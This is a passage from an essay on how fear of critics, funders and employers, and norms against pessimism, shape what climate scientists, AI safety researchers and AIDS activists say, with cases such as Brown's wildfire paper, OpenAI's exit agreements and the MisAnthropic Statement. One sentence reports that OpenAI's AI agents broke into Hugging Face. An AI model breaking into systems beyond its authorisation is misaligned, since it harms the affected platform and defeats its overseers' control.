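2. print several rougher estimates side by side;
3. describe their total as a probable lower bound;
4. assume that the ice would go on flowing much as it already was, and make no forecast of further change.

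They took the fourth option. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and a lead author, said that lots of people had wanted them to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in", because they did not know enough to give an answer. That was a defensible reason not to print a number for the missing part, but a weaker one for printing a total without it, since they could have called that total a lower bound and explained why.

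Consensus doesn't always lead to understatement. If a few experts thought the answer might be as low as 0.01, the group would leave that out too. Whether the group understates or overstates a risk depends on where the experts disagree, and on ice sheets they disagree mostly about how bad things could get. In 2021 the IPCC got around this problem by giving a likely range for sea level rise and adding separately that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100.

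### Seepage

Opponents may also affect which questions scientists ask. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015), in *Seepage*, argue that claims invented to cast doubt on climate science had entered the work of the scientists rebutting them. They suggest three psychological explanations. People who know that others stereotype them as alarmists will try not to sound alarming. When a minority is loud enough, members of the majority may wrongly think that few others share their view (pluralistic ignorance). And people tend to think that propaganda works on others more than on themselves, so they don't guard against it.

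After the exceptionally hot year of 1998, surface temperatures rose more slowly than usual for some years, and opponents announced that global warming had stopped. Lewandowsky and colleagues examined more than 40 scientific papers on this "pause". The subject filled two special issues of Nature journals in 2014, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. Yet the planet had warmed unusually fast over the fifteen years to 2007, and the team found no similar effort to explain that. Scientists had long known that temperatures fluctuate from decade to decade while carbon dioxide climbs steadily. Now some of them began their papers by presenting a fluctuation as a puzzle, in one case as "challenging the prevailing view that anthropogenic forcing causes climate warming".

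Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, doubted that any climate scientist really thought warming had stopped. He also pointed out an innocent reason to study short-term changes, which was that governments had begun asking for forecasts a decade ahead to help them plan. Lewandowsky largely agrees on the first point in his reply, published in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*. He says the scientists who wrote the pause papers did not believe that warming had stopped, but framed the slowdown as a fundamental challenge anyway. In the same post, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, says he has been attacked for his public statements and can't help thinking that the attacks cause him to "water down" what he says.

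Lewandowsky and colleagues accept the findings of the pause research and say that climate scientists learned more about natural variation from it. Their claim about seepage therefore concerns emphasis and wording, and is no reason to think that any published estimate of warming was too low. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, helped write both *Seepage* and the least-drama paper, so the two papers did not reach the same conclusion independently.

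### A wildfire paper in *Nature*

Patrick Brown thinks the pressure runs the other way. He is a climate scientist at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. In August 2023 he and seven co-authors reported in *Nature* that warming had made days of explosive wildfire growth in California about 25% more frequent. Six days later, he published *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published* in The Free Press.

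Brown said that he had framed the study to please the journal, but he did not retract anything. The study held constant everything except temperature and the dryness that comes with it, although forest management and the number of fires people start may matter just as much. He had also reported the risk of a fire burning more than 10,000 acres in a day rather than the number of acres burned, which yields less impressive percentages. In his view, the editors of prestigious journals want papers that show climate change doing harm and point towards cutting emissions, and researchers who need jobs learn to write such papers.

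*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, denied that the journal has a preferred narrative. Carbon Brief's *Scientists pour cold water on claims of 'journal bias'* (2023) reports her counterexamples, including a study that blamed the decline of the Amazon's carbon sink mainly on weaker law enforcement. She accused Brown of poor research practices and noted that his paper's referees had raised the missing factors. The published reviews partly support her. One referee listed vegetation, ignitions and firefighting as complications, and Brown and his co-authors answered that accounting for everything at once would be "very difficult". Brown replies in the Breakthrough Institute's *Correcting the Record Regarding My Essay in The Free Press* that the referees were asking whether he had measured the effect of temperature properly, and never told him to study a broader question. He also says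 that no editor pressed him and that he can't be certain *Nature* would have refused a broader paper.

The journalist Robinson Meyer pressed Brown further in Heatmap's *An Interview With the Climate Scientist at the Center of a Scandal*. Brown agreed that he had not known how much the other factors mattered when he began the work. He also agreed that the effect of temperature was easier to isolate, but said this was because researchers had designed their data sets around climate. Meyer asked whether this was just how science works. Brown said one could call it that, but that a paper which diluted the climate story would no longer be a *Nature* paper.

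Since then he has offered two more pieces of evidence. The first is the rejection of his second paper, which found that clearing flammable vegetation could cancel the effect of warming on California's fire danger. According to Grist, *Nature*, *Science* and two other prominent journals turned it down. But by Brown's own figures, *Nature* rejects about 92% of submissions and *Science* about 94%, so an average paper would fail at both about 86% of the time (0.92 × 0.94). His case was also unusual, because he had just accused *Nature* of bias. For the second, he reviewed the 50 leading climate papers in the two journals over five years, in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Social Feedback Loops That Constrain Climate Science*. He judged that almost three-quarters of them encouraged faster cuts in emissions and that none concentrated on the risks of restricting energy too much. But Brown classified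 the papers himself and had a strong view of the answer, and the imbalance he found could also reflect the actual balance of risks.

Scientists less committed to this claim support a milder version of it. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who used to work at the Breakthrough Institute, told Grist that a dramatic finding greatly improves a paper's chances at the top journals, much as bad news sells newspapers. Ken Caldeira, who supervised Brown at Stanford, said that referees are probably easier on results they already believe.

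The response to Brown's essay was much what a fearful climate scientist would have predicted. *The Daily Telegraph* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Climate change expert overhyped his findings", and Fox News invited Brown on air, but he declined. Schmidt called his conduct "monumentally unethical". Other researchers privately sent Brown admiring emails. His co-authors wrote to *Nature* that none of them shared his perspective, but Grist reports that at least one had privately approved of the essay and called him a "badass".

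### Hansen's acceleration papers

Hansen, long retired from NASA, has continued to make alarming forecasts. *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, which he published with an international team in 2025, attributes about half of a two-year warming of more than 0.4 °C to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It attributes most of the rest to a 2020 rule that made ships burn cleaner fuel, because pollution from the old fuel had been reflecting sunlight. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported two further claims: that the rate of warming since 2010 was more than 50% higher than in the previous four decades, and that a major ocean current could shut down by 2050.

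Other scientists disagreed in public and gave reasons. One told Inside Climate News, in *New Research Led by James Hansen Documents Global Warming Acceleration*, that current calculations of ice loss don't support the projections by Hansen's team. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had responded to Hansen's earlier work by noting that the recent jump was within the range that models project. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who hosted the launch, said that none of the hundreds of climate scientists he had spoken to had been right more consistently than Hansen. *Has Global Warming Accelerated*, a response on the website Climate Uncensored, attributed the differences to assumptions and incomplete data. A few days later, *Global Warming Has Accelerated. Why?* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) recalled fondly a time when the field had leaders who were respected for their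 broad knowledge.

Some critics had doubted that warming had sped up. In March 2026 Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf published a study whose title states that warming has accelerated significantly. In a guest commentary on RealClimate, *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Nathan Lenssen (2026) discussed how far to trust that result and what it means for the future. If Foster and Rahmstorf are right, Hansen was right about the acceleration, but his explanation of it and his forecast for the ocean current could still be wrong. Mann's point could also hold, because a faster rate can still lie within the models' range.

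Whether or not Hansen's figures are right, scientists do not seem reticent in this dispute. In 2006 he could not name one glaciologist who would back him in public. Twenty years later, scientists were arguing under their own names about how fast the planet is warming, and some sided with him.

### Committees and journals

There is good evidence that the IPCC reports of 2001 and 2007 understated changes in sea level, ice sheets and Arctic sea ice. The evidence of understatement is weak for hurricanes and for global temperature, which the panel overestimated in 1990 and forecast fairly well afterwards. How much of the understatement came from fear of opponents is uncertain. Scientists' dislike of drama and the limits of their models would probably have produced some of it anyway.

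Overstatement is most plausible where Brown located it, in prestigious journals' papers on how much damage climate change does compared with other causes. The evidence there is thinner and may stay that way, because researchers can check a sea-level forecast against later measurements but can't observe California without the warming to test the 25% estimate.

Both biases can exist at once because committees and journals select for different things. A committee tends to drop claims that some of its members dispute, while an editor who rejects nine papers in ten looks for ones that stand out. A glaciologist with a frightening estimate might have much more trouble getting it into an IPCC summary than into *Nature*.

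## How dependence on funders and employers discourages criticism

In AI safety, the people a critic is most likely to offend often pay her or her colleagues, or might want to hire her next year. Fear of losing money or work can keep her quiet even if they never threaten her and don't know she has a criticism. Climate scientists are less exposed to this pressure from lobbyists, who can embarrass them but don't usually pay them.

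### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a researcher wants to publish a criticism, and each of her funders has a 5% chance of taking offence and dropping her. If one funder pays for everything, she has a 5% chance of losing her whole budget. If ten funders pay a tenth each and decide independently, she has a 40% chance of losing at least one, but only about a 1% chance of losing three or more. Her average loss is 5% of her budget in both cases. But she can probably get through a year on nine-tenths of her budget and not on nothing, so depending on a single funder deters her far more than depending on ten.

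A researcher who publishes a critical article may also put her colleagues' jobs at risk. If twenty people, including her, depend on the same grant, a 5% chance of losing it amounts to one lost job on average, and 95% of that expected loss falls on people who did not write the article and will get no credit for it. They have a reason to ask her to hold it back even if they agree with it, and she may do so out of concern for them.

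Nobody knows how likely critics are to lose funding because of what they write. Funders turn down many applications, often without giving a reason, so a critic who loses a grant can't tell whether her article had anything to do with it, and her colleagues will guess. A funder's statement that it welcomes criticism is weak evidence, because a vindictive funder would say the same. Funders are also entitled to turn down work they think is bad, and some critics do bad work.

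### Who pays for AI safety

AI safety is closer to having one funder than ten. These are rough estimates of philanthropic spending on the field, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
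| Others | about 30 | about 50 |

Coefficient's share was about 72% in 2025 and should fall to about 56% in 2026. Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding up the results. For 2025 that gives

0.72² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.05² + ... ≈ 0.54

The field was slightly more concentrated than one with two equal funders, which would score 0.5. The estimates for 2026 give 0.38, between the scores for two and three equal funders. The table leaves out spending by governments and AI companies, and it counts some money twice because Coefficient also gives to some of the smaller funders. Coefficient's own figure for its 2025 commitments is lower, at $351 million, which would make its share about 69%.

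The field briefly had another large funder in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February, and by September it had committed about $160 million across several causes. FTX collapsed in November, and grantees lost money they were counting on.

Coefficient Giving's staff see the concentration of funding as a problem. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appeals to other donors, partly to correct the organisation's own blind spots. The staff admit, for example, that they were slow to notice that technical safety research was becoming more valuable. They also report that many of their top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. This protects the grantees but makes them more dependent on their other donors. If a group lets Coefficient's main backer supply no more than half its budget,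 it may have to give up a dollar from that backer for every dollar another donor withdraws.

Coefficient also advises more than twenty other donors on AI safety, so some of their funding reflects its staff's judgement too. Changing jobs may not free a researcher from Coefficient's influence either. The organisation has paid for introductory courses, a mentoring programme whose graduates go on to AI companies and government, and several of the research groups and think tanks that might hire her.

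Much of the new money will come from people who own shares in AI companies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. Most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but 1% would be more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Many employees will also have fortunes to give away, although they cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Hundreds of separate donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but would not make it easier to criticise Anthropic, because groups hoping for gifts from the company's staff have a reason to be polite about it.

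In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A group like this depends on a funder for money and on a company for access to what it investigates.

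The funders, evaluators and companies also have people in common. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) collects similar cases among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called on companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran Longview's AI programme. Bak-Coleman is hostile to the field and regards warnings that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks. His examples show that these people know one another, but not that anyone has softened a finding. One of Guidelight's founders, Steven Adler, is among Anthropic's harshest public critics.

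### *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, a paper about how scholars study threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argued that the field's most influential framework, which they called the techno-utopian approach, relies on moral views that most people don't hold. These include transhumanism (the hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits) and strong longtermism (the view that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future). They also accused its proponents of defining terms loosely, neglecting other risk researchers' methods, and recommending measures that could themselves be dangerous. They wanted scholars to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of how bad that would be, and to give the public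 a say in the field's policy advice. Both said they agreed with parts of the views they were criticising.

Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of their paper, after more than twenty people had reviewed it. They had picked about half of the reviewers because those people were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued courteously and improved the paper, but some accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Others said the critique was invalid because the community already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer and Kemp, these same people then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because they were afraid of offending funders. Senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient).

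Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, which they had considered publishing anonymously. Many effective altruists who read it thanked them privately, and some said they had reached the same conclusions but asked not to be named. Cremer and Kemp said of the fear of funders, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and is a leading advocate of longtermism, replied publicly while on holiday that he had only skimmed the paper but was sorry about what its writers had gone through. He said he would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or of their practical implications, and asked for suggestions, which he would try to consider by the end of January. The following year, effective altruists offered prizes for critical essays.

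MacAskill's reply is some evidence that the senior scholars were too pessimistic. A critic of longtermism might have expected to offend him, yet he offered money. But he did not run Open Philanthropy, the funder the scholars had named, and he made the offer after Cremer and Kemp had taken the risk. A public promise to fund critics in general also does little to reassure someone who wonders how a particular grantmaker will view her next application.

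According to Cremer and Kemp, the people who tried to stop their paper had already told them directly that the critique was wrong. This makes it less likely that the warnings about funders were only a kinder way of saying the paper was weak, though some reviewers may have meant them that way. Cremer and Kemp also complained that reviewers demanded far more proof from them than the field had ever demanded for some of its favourite ideas, such as speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. That may be true, but most authors who attack a consensus have to meet a higher standard, even in fields with plenty of funders.

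### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, some 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper drew on his public remarks when she reported the terms in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. A few days later, Piper published corporate documents from 2023,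 signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. She also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees seven days to sign.

OpenAI then told its former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included such clauses. It said it would stop using them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

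If Altman was right that nobody had ever lost equity, OpenAI had discouraged criticism without ever imposing the penalty. A former employee with as much at stake as Kokotajlo, who saw only a 5% chance that the company would enforce the penalty, would still have faced an expected loss of $85,000 for a critical remark. The people who signed the agreement could not mention it, so the lack of complaints before May 2024 was no evidence that they felt free to talk.

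In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let people criticise them. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They may have worried about losing their jobs, or about finding new ones in an industry with few leading employers. Whistleblower laws would not necessarily have protected them, because much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

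### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers, technologists and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for regulation that suits it. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more specific charge that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

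The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said the center had joined a coalition. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) said the center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields medallists and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did the heads of two organisations that want to pause its development.

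Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, has also claimed that AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name the groups or give an example.

The list of signatories partly fits his claim. Of the 92 signatories displayed on the website, nearly half were professors, eleven of them emeritus, and few professors depend on AI safety funders for a salary. Max Tegmark and two colleagues signed from the Future of Life Institute, which has had its own large endowment since a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. The displayed names included nobody from Redwood Research or METR, two of the best-known groups that study AI companies' models. But organisers display famous names, and other safety organisations did sign, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several campaign groups. An evaluator also has a good reason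 not to condemn a company whose models it tests, since people need to trust it to be impartial.

Other groups may not have signed because they disagreed. Someone could accept every factual charge and still think it wrong to single out Anthropic, believing it more careful than its rivals, which are racing to build the same technology. Others may have disliked the wording or the other signatories. If Hendrycks asked such people to sign, they could easily have turned him down by saying that they agreed but had to think of their funders, so agreement expressed in private may have been insincere.

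Hendrycks also had an interest in the claim, because it lets every missing signature count as possible support. The lack of names should not count heavily against him, though, since naming the groups would have betrayed them if they were afraid. His claim is therefore little more than a reason to investigate. Adler similarly told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew, whom he did not name either, considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

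An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its original vision. This general defence has no bearing on whether other groups were afraid to sign. The groups that declined are probably better placed than Anthropic to settle that question, since they could explain their reasons. A group that declined because it disagreed would have little to lose by saying so, but groups rarely make public statements about letters they didn't sign.

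### Evidence that silence leaves behind

Most people who report this pressure to stay silent spoke up anyway. Cremer and Kemp published their paper, and Kokotajlo chose to be free to speak even though he thought he would lose his equity. Researchers who dropped their critical papers are rarely heard from. The available firsthand accounts are good evidence that some people were afraid, but they can't show how many others were, or how much worthwhile criticism the field lost.

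Contracts are better evidence than anonymous quotations because they can prove that a penalty for criticism exists, as one page of OpenAI's exit papers did. But most funders never put a penalty in writing, so the absence of one doesn't show whether a funder would punish critics. Grant records would help more. An outsider could compare renewal rates for grantees who had criticised a funder's views with those for similar grantees who had not, and a large difference would be hard to explain away. The comparison would still miss people who kept quiet to get their grants renewed.

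When a funder disappears, people who depended on it no longer have that reason to keep quiet. In March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed, *Time* reported that several of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned leaders of effective altruism about him years earlier. Few effective altruists had heard about those warnings while he was giving money away. Fear of losing his money may explain some of that. But the warnings were private and came before he was a major donor, and almost everyone found them easier to believe after his arrest.

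## Why pessimism is discouraged, and whether the reasons hold

Members of a cause often want pessimists to keep quiet even when nobody's grant is at stake, because they think that predicting failure helps to bring it about. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People put less work into a project when they expect it to fail.
2. When a respected colleague predicts failure, other people come to expect it too.
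3. Predicting failure therefore makes failure more likely.

Merton named this mechanism the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that collapses because its depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He also noted the opposite case, in which people hear a forecast and act to prevent it from coming true. A bank depends on its depositors' confidence, but a virus spreads the same way whatever researchers expect. A forecast about AIDS, the climate or AI can affect the outcome only by changing what people do.

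Researchers who are persuaded by a pessimist may move to other work. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, each of whom contributes 0.2 percentage points of a 20% chance of success. A pessimist convinces them that their main approach is failing, and ten quit, which lowers the chance to 18%. If 15 of the remaining 90 move to work that is twice as productive, the chance rises to 21%, higher than before. If only five move, it rises to 19%, still lower than before.

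A low chance of success isn't in itself a reason to stop, either. Someone who raises a cause's chances from 5% to 6% has done as much good as someone who raises them from 50% to 51%. Giving up makes sense if effort makes no difference, but effort can make a difference even when a cause will probably fail. People who want pessimists to keep quiet assume that listeners will mistake a low chance of success for proof that effort is useless.

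### Kramer's warning

The writer Larry Kramer published "1,112 and Counting" in the *New York Native* on 14 March 1983. The title referred to the number of serious AIDS cases in the United States so far. Kramer told gay men, "Our continued existence depends on just how angry you can get" (quoted in OutHistory, *Larry Kramer's "1,112 and Counting" published*).

Much of Kramer's article dealt with specific problems. *1983. HIV/AIDS* (2015), from Gay in the 80s, reprints his complaint about Sloan-Kettering, which treated the second-most AIDS patients of any centre in New York. An old rule let the hospital admit only one dermatology patient a week, and the hospital classed Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS, as dermatology. Kramer also reported that the federal Centers for Disease Control had stopped interviewing patients because there were too many. He ended by asking for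 volunteers for civil disobedience.

Some gay men had thought Kramer an alarmist since 1981, when he began asking them for money for research. The playwright Robert Chesley answered an early appeal by accusing him of secretly believing that gay men deserved to die for their promiscuity. A writer in POZ, a magazine about HIV, remembered finding most of Kramer's work "unconvincingly shrill", but decided he was right about why the country had let AIDS spread. Kramer was also closer to the true numbers than people who told him to calm down. By the end of 1995, AIDS had killed more than 300,000 Americans.

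Kramer's article doesn't seem to have made anyone give up. Six weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *United in fear* (1983) reported that fear of the disease was mobilising gay men, and Gay Sonoma's *Claiming our power in the HIV-AIDS epidemic* credits him with making them less willing to stay quiet. His influence is hard to check, because the rising number of cases would have frightened people anyway and ACT UP did not form for another four years.

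Kramer's forecast was also conditional. "Unless we fight for our lives, we shall die" gives the reader a reason to fight that "we shall die" alone would not.

### Despair in ACT UP

The sociologist Deborah Gould belonged to ACT UP for many years and then wrote *Moving Politics* (2009), a history of the movement's emotions. In her account, gay communities met the first years of the AIDS epidemic with stoicism, nursing the sick and trying to look respectable. By 1987 many had decided that respectability had failed. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of the book, they had been stunned in 1986 when the Supreme Court upheld a state law against gay sex. ACT UP members said that the government should be ashamed of its neglect and that gay people had no reason to be ashamed. They urged one another to turn grief into anger, and Gould thinks this helped the movement flourish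 into the early 1990s.

By then friends were still dying and the drugs were still disappointing. Many members began to despair, and Gould argues that the group, which had learned to turn other painful feelings into anger, did not accept despair. Admitting it felt like abandoning the sick. Members who felt it tended to treat it as a private failing, and many of them drifted away. If Gould is right, the norm against despair, which was meant to keep people working, helped drive some of them out.

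It is hard to tell how many left for that reason. ACT UP was losing members to death, exhaustion and internal splits at the same time, and Gould relies partly on what former members remembered years later. In 1996 new drug combinations began to keep people with HIV alive, so anyone who gave up in 1993 did so about three years too soon. That supports the people who wanted everyone to hold on, but it doesn't show that forbidding talk of despair helped anyone do so. Gould does not think despair has to end in withdrawal. In Upping the Anti's *AIDS Activism and the Politics of Emotion*, an interview about the book, she speaks of camaraderie among people who are politically depressed.

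### Pessimists who keep working

Expecting failure does not necessarily make researchers stop working. In 2021 *Nature* contacted the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's latest report on the physical science of climate change, and 92 replied. Six in ten expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, and 4% thought the world would stay within 1.5 °C, the more ambitious of the two limits in the Paris agreement. Yet two-thirds said they engaged in climate advocacy, according to Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming*, and a quarter of those had joined demonstrations.

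In 2024, *The Guardian* ran a larger survey, which 380 of 843 lead authors and review editors answered. Of those who answered, 77% expected at least 2.5 °C of warming and 6% thought warming would stay within 1.5 °C. *Climate experts surveyed for views on future warming* (Lejtenyi, 2024) describes a journal survey of 211 IPCC authors, which also found that most expected more than 2 °C.

These surveys can't settle the matter, because they would have missed scientists who despaired and left the field. Some of those who stayed had come close to leaving. The Guardian's *‘Hopeless and broken’* quotes Camille Parmesan, an ecologist who had considered becoming a nightclub singer until young activists at the 2009 Copenhagen summit changed her mind. Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller in Mexico, became depressed and for a time was "unable to do anything". She now expects 3 °C of warming and has gone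 back to work, so that powerful people can't claim that nobody told them.

Henri Waisman, a researcher in Paris, gave a different reason for carrying on: every tenth of a degree matters. This is a good answer to despair about the climate, since a world that misses 1.5 °C can still avoid 2.5 °C. The same argument would have applied to AIDS, because a drug that saved half the patients was worth having. It works less well for people trying to prevent a single irreversible disaster, so the first premise may be truer of AI safety than of climate science.

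### Experiments on gloomy messages

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming. A control group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. They could also do a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

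The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other message. It also reduced the number of trees people earned. Among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, it seemed to lower support for climate policies. Someone could therefore cite these results selectively to argue either that gloom motivates people or that it does the reverse.

The result for trees seems to support the first premise, and Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after concluding that nothing helps. But two quite different messages also reduced tree planting. One invited people to work together, and the other had them write a letter to a child who would read it in the future. The letter increased policy support more than anything else in the study. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out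 of patience before the planting task, which came last. When the researchers adjusted for time, only some of the negative effects remained.

A hopeful message about collective action that had succeeded increased belief and policy support, but none of the eleven messages led people to plant more trees than the control group. In a linked study, academics tried to predict the effects on American participants. For tree planting, their predictions were no better than a rule of thumb such as "nothing will work". Experts who are sure that gloom paralyses or rouses people should probably be less confident.

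The study also has limited bearing on research communities. Its participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a survey. They were told how bad climate change would be, but not that efforts to stop it would fail.

### Doomism and the 1.5 °C limit

Michael Mann has argued against climate "doomism" for years. In Harvard University's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), he says that the science doesn't support it and that it may lead to inaction. He adds that polluters encourage it because it keeps likely campaigners from taking part. Some of the people he has in mind believe that the Arctic has already released enough methane to doom humanity. They are mistaken, and Mann can correct them whether or not pessimism leads to inaction.

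The label has since spread to people who are harder to dismiss. *Action on climate change faces new threat* (Mann and Hotez, 2025) applies the term "soft doomism" to the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. Its examples are Hansen and the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson, neither of whom has stopped campaigning. Mann and Hotez object that Hansen treats a guess about politics as physics, and that he uses it to promote geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the planet, which they consider dangerous. Both objections are fair subjects for argument. But Mann and Hotez also complain that polluters benefit when prominent climate scientists are set against each other, which would be true even if Hansen were right.

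Their evidence that doomism stops people from acting consists largely of rude Twitter posts, which show only that doomers dislike Mann. Extinction Rebellion, the protest group that began blocking roads in 2018, is at least one large counterexample. Its founders expected catastrophe, as Bendell (2023) points out in *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work*. Bendell has a stake in the question because his own writing predicts social collapse, but Extinction Rebellion clearly did act. Stuart (2026), in *Rejecting Climate Doomism*, says that many other people "look away and do nothing". Both could be right, since protesters are easier to count than people who do nothing.

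Scientists also disagreed over whether to say that the world would miss the 1.5 °C limit. In 2022 Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher in Norway, said he could count on one hand the climate scientists he knew who privately thought the limit was possible. Scientific American's *The World Will Likely Miss 1.5 Degrees C* asked why so few scientists publicly said it wasn't. Peters answered that some feared people would give up, and that anyone who expressed doubt met "pretty aggressive pushback" from activists and some colleagues. Doubters felt as if they were abandoning the small island states.

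More than 500 academics signed a letter from the group Scientist Rebellion that made the opposite argument about morale. They warned that calling the 1.5 °C limit achievable might encourage governments to delay by suggesting there was still time. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner of Climate Analytics replied that nothing in the science ruled out 1.5 °C, and that scientists should not present their political expectations as findings. His concern about political expectations was reasonable, because almost three-quarters of the authors in the *Guardian* survey blamed a lack of political will, and physical scientists such as glaciologists have no special expertise in politics.

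Peters's private count weakens the second premise, because a forecast can't do much to discourage colleagues who already believe it. It could have discouraged voters and ministers, who kept hearing that the target was still achievable.

They stopped hearing it quite recently. At the UN talks of November 2025, people finally said aloud that the limit was slipping away (RNZ, 2025). *UN says world must navigate 'reality' of 1.5C overshoot* (Perry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) became the first UN agency to state unambiguously that the world would cross it. Debra Roberts, one of the authors, said governments now had to prepare for a period above the limit, and added, "None of our plans are prepared for that." If she is right, years of reticence did harm, because officials are unlikely to plan for something they say won't happen.

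Bill Hare, who runs Climate Analytics, said the assessment risked becoming "a call to apathy" because it did a poor job of showing a way out. He too expects the world to pass 1.5 °C, so his objection was to the presentation. UNEP's next report, in October, gave more detail about how temperatures could come back down. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) says that in the best remaining scenario warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and then falls. Emissions would have to drop 45% by 2035, but countries' current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

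Nobody can yet tell whether this candour has made governments try less. Keeping up hope has been tried for longer. The research group Climate Action Tracker reports that climate action has stalled for the fifth year running (Beament, 2026, *World goes over climate cliff*). It estimates that current policies would lead to 2.7 °C of warming by 2100, the same as it estimated in 2021. For most of those five years, official negotiators still treated 1.5 °C as achievable. Keeping up hope did not end the stall, though governments might have done even less without the target.

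### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that its new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the forecast was serious. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the opening: "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The post upset some readers. One wrote that it had brought them to tears, noted that other people seemed fine, and asked for guidance on coping.

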